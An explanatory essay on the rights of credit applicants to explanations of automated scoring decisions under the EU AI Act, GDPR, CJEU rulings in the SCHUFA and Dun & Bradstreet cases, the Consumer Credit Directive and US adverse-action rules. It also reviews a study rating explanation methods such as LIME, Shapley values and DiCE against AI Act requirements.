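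Under another provision of the Omnibus, systems already in use when the high-risk rules start will be covered only if their design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities must bring such systems into line by August 2030 regardless, but private companies have no such deadline. If the lender started using its formula in November 2027 and then did not change its design, it might never owe its applicants an explanation under Article 86. It is unclear whether updating the weights every year would count as a significant change.

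Applicants will also need someone to complain to. When the Omnibus was published, only a few member states had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

### When a score counts as a decision

Until the high-risk rules start, European applicants depend mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data whether or not a company uses AI. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can make such decisions when, for example, it needs them to enter a contract. The person can then contest the decision, give their own point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

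A lender might try to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "refuse". The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in December 2023, after a bank refused someone a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave the applicant only general information about its methods and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, there would be a gap in applicants' protection, because the bank doesn't know how the score was calculated and the agency could deny having made a decision.

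An officer's reliance on a score therefore matters legally. Suppose the lender bought its scores from an agency, and its officers followed them in 94 of 100 cases because the explanations were persuasive. A court could well find that the lender draws strongly on the scores, which would entitle applicants to an explanation from the agency. But officers who examined every file independently might also agree with the agency 94 times. The Court set no percentage, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell the two situations apart.

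The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive avoids much of this difficulty. Article 18(8) applies whenever a lender's assessment of a consumer *involves* automated processing, even if an officer makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated part and its effect on the decision. They can also put their case to the lender and ask for a review. An applicant with a signed contract for a better job would therefore have a right to raise it with the lender, which a right to an explanation alone doesn't provide. The directive doesn't guarantee that the review will change the decision.

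These older rights narrow the scope of Article 86, which applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme, published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical impact for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems. That is probably correct for consumer lending. Article 86 could make more difference to job applicants, who have no equivalent of the credit directive. Article 22 of the GDPR may not help them if a recruiter uses an AI ranking but thinks seriously about each candidate, because the decision then isn't solely automated.

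### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The most detailed judgment on what an explanation must contain came from the Court of Justice of the European Union, in a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. A phone company refused the contract to a customer, whom the Court called CK, because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that she was puzzled because her credit score was good. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to explain the logic involved, or at least to give adequate reasons why it couldn't. According to the Court of Justice, CK then had to go back to court to have that ruling enforced, and the second court asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

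In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that people can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't just hand over a complicated formula. The company doesn't have to disclose its algorithm. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* stresses that the rule is meant to let people exercise their other rights effectively, such as the right to contest the decision.

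In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, the Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual explanation, so the idea Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 now has some support from the EU's highest court.

But this suggestion lets the lender choose among several true counterfactuals. A letter that mentions only an income of 45,000 does describe a change that would have led to approval, but it would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the judgment. It omits one of the principles the lender applied, and the applicant can't contest the use of their postcode if they don't know about it. A better letter would list all the data used, show how each item counted, and then give a few changes that would have led to approval.

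National authorities can punish companies for explanations that are too general. In 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected a customer's application for a credit card. The customer had a good credit score and a high regular income, and asked why. The bank described its scoring procedure in general terms but refused to say why it thought this customer was a poor risk.

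These cases show how persistent an individual may need to be. The judgment came three years after the Vienna court asked for guidance, and over that time the phone contract would have cost CK €360. Few people would litigate for so long over so little money, but CK did, and everyone who asks for an explanation now benefits.

### Secrecy and cost

Dun & Bradstreet mainly argued that a fuller explanation would reveal trade secrets. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting these, since a competitor could copy a scoring model that took years to develop. Austrian law generally excluded access to information if disclosing it would endanger a business secret.

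The Court rejected that kind of general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a procedure *in camera*, or behind closed doors. The law firm Stibbe, in *CJEU confirms “right of explanation” in battle between trade secrets*, expects the judgment to significantly affect organisations that make automated decisions about people. Antunes (2025), in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, argues for revising laws and practices that treat trade secrets as an automatic shield.

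This is a sensible compromise, because the information an applicant needs is usually less sensitive than what a competitor wants. The lender can tell the applicant that their postcode lowered their score by a point without publishing the default records behind it. The compromise works less well when the applicant wants to dispute the secret itself, such as the use of postcodes, because it then has the usual drawback of confidential oversight.

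The other objection is cost. In its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a European federation of consumer organisations, asks for guidelines that would encourage companies to explain significant automated decisions without being asked. Companies would probably answer that most people don't want an explanation badly enough to ask for one.

In the earlier example, explaining all 2,000 refusals cost £250 for each of the 40 people refused because of wrong debt records. If only one refused applicant in 20 asks, the lender sends 100 explanations for £500 and can expect to reach 2 of the 40, which is also £250 each. Explaining only on request therefore saves money by leaving the other 38 uninformed. It would lower the cost per person reached only if wrongly refused people were more likely to ask than everyone else. Perhaps they are, since CK and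 the Berlin customer both knew their finances were sound, but many people never suspect an error.

BEUC also wants companies that refuse to provide an explanation to give reasons within a short deadline, and it wants explanations to help people complain to the authorities. An applicant would ask the lender for an explanation under Article 86, then complain under Article 85 if the answer suggested that the lender had broken the Act, for instance because no human had really overseen the system. Individual explanations would then also serve the public, because one well-informed complaint could lead an authority to examine every applicant the lender had refused. But the explanations would have to describe the lender's oversight and the quality of its data, which Article 86 doesn't mention explicitly.

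### The American notice

US law has long required lenders to explain refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The lender normally has 30 days to do this after it receives a completed application. The duty applies however the lender makes the decision, whether or not it uses AI or involves a loan officer.

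In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rules, told lenders that complex models don't excuse vague reasons. The agency can withdraw this guidance, and a new administration may want it to. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute, so only Congress can remove it.

The official commentary on the rules, Regulation B, advises that listing more than four reasons in the notice is unlikely to help. A lender can name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or of those who only just qualified.

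These two methods can produce different notices for the same person. Suppose people who only just qualify for the imaginary lender's loans have, on average, an income of 40,000, debts of 6,667 and a postcode risk of 2.

| | Points of the refused applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Debt | −3 | −3 | −2 |
| Postcode risk | −2 | −1 | −2 |
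| Score | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The notice lists income and postcode under the first method but only debt under the second. A lender that prefers not to discuss postcodes could choose the second method and still comply fully with the commentary. Shanklin and colleagues found this kind of choice when they examined a bank's procedure for selecting reasons.

The American system gives reasons even to people who would never have thought to ask about the formula, while the European rules promise a fuller account to those who do ask. Applicants would do best with both, getting a short list of reasons in the refusal letter and a right to have the complete procedure explained afterwards.

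### Whether explanation software can meet these duties

Companies will want to know whether they can comply by installing a popular explanation tool. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to help them choose. They went through 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and selected those that at least ten of the surveys cited. They then rated each method from 1 to 5 on three broad properties:

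- faithfulness to the model, including any unfairness in it
- robustness, or whether similar cases get similar explanations and how easily someone can manipulate them
- complexity, including how many factors the explanation mentions and how detailed it is.

A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each article of the AI Act requires. A formula combines these requirements with the ratings to give every method a compliance score between 0 and 1 for each article.

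Some of the ratings behind the scores are shown here. DiCE is a tool that searches for several different counterfactuals.

| | Mentions only factors that mattered | Leaves out no factor that mattered | Stable | Hard to manipulate | Few factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley values | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

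A lender would be unwise to base its legal explanations on LIME. The rating for DiCE is more worrying, because DiCE produces counterfactuals, the only kind of explanation that the Court of Justice has suggested might be enough. Its stability score of 1 means that two applicants with nearly identical finances could get quite different advice, and either could reasonably ask which letter describes the procedure "actually applied".

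Sovrano and colleagues say that their scores don't prove compliance. They asked ChatGPT for initial ratings, then reviewed them against the research literature and changed all of them, so the scores reflect the researchers' judgement and not a new test. The ratings also compare the methods only with one another. The top marks for Shapley values apply to exact calculations, but lenders' software often approximates these values.

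The study's bigger limitation is that it rates what a method can extract from a model. No such method can show an applicant how the officer used the score, which Article 86 requires, or identify the groups the formula might harm, which Article 27 requires. Sovrano and colleagues observe that computer scientists often define explanations narrowly, as accounts of an algorithm, while the law uses them to promote accountability, human control and respect for rights. The lender's staff will have to write much of any explanation the law requires themselves.

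### What the law leaves out

Nearly all these rights belong to the person a decision is about. They help an applicant who lost a point for their postcode, but the applicant can't use them to learn how many neighbours lost one too. A lender could give every applicant an explanation that satisfied the Court of Justice and still approve 80% of applicants in one area and 40% in another. Discrimination law might forbid the postcode rule if postcode acted as a proxy for ethnicity, but someone would first have to compare outcomes for different ethnic groups.

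A few provisions of the AI Act make that easier. Since July 2026, providers and deployers have been allowed to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The lender could use this data to check whether its postcode rule mainly harms one ethnic group. However, the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the extended permission doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

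Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, for the documents they need, and those authorities can demand them from the lender. An equality body could obtain the lender's Article 27 assessment this way and compare it with complaints from residents. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, and that member states can require public bodies to scrutinise systems more rigorously before using them. A government could, for example, make its welfare offices publish their assessments, which would have helped the groups that challenged SyRI.

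Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act, so applicants don't each have to pursue a case as persistently as CK did. But lenders have few duties under the Act until December 2027.

The shopkeepers who lose business when local people can't borrow have no right to an explanation under any of these rules. The lender might list them among the people its formula affects, since Article 27 isn't limited to people the formula scores, but that would help them only if an official read the list.
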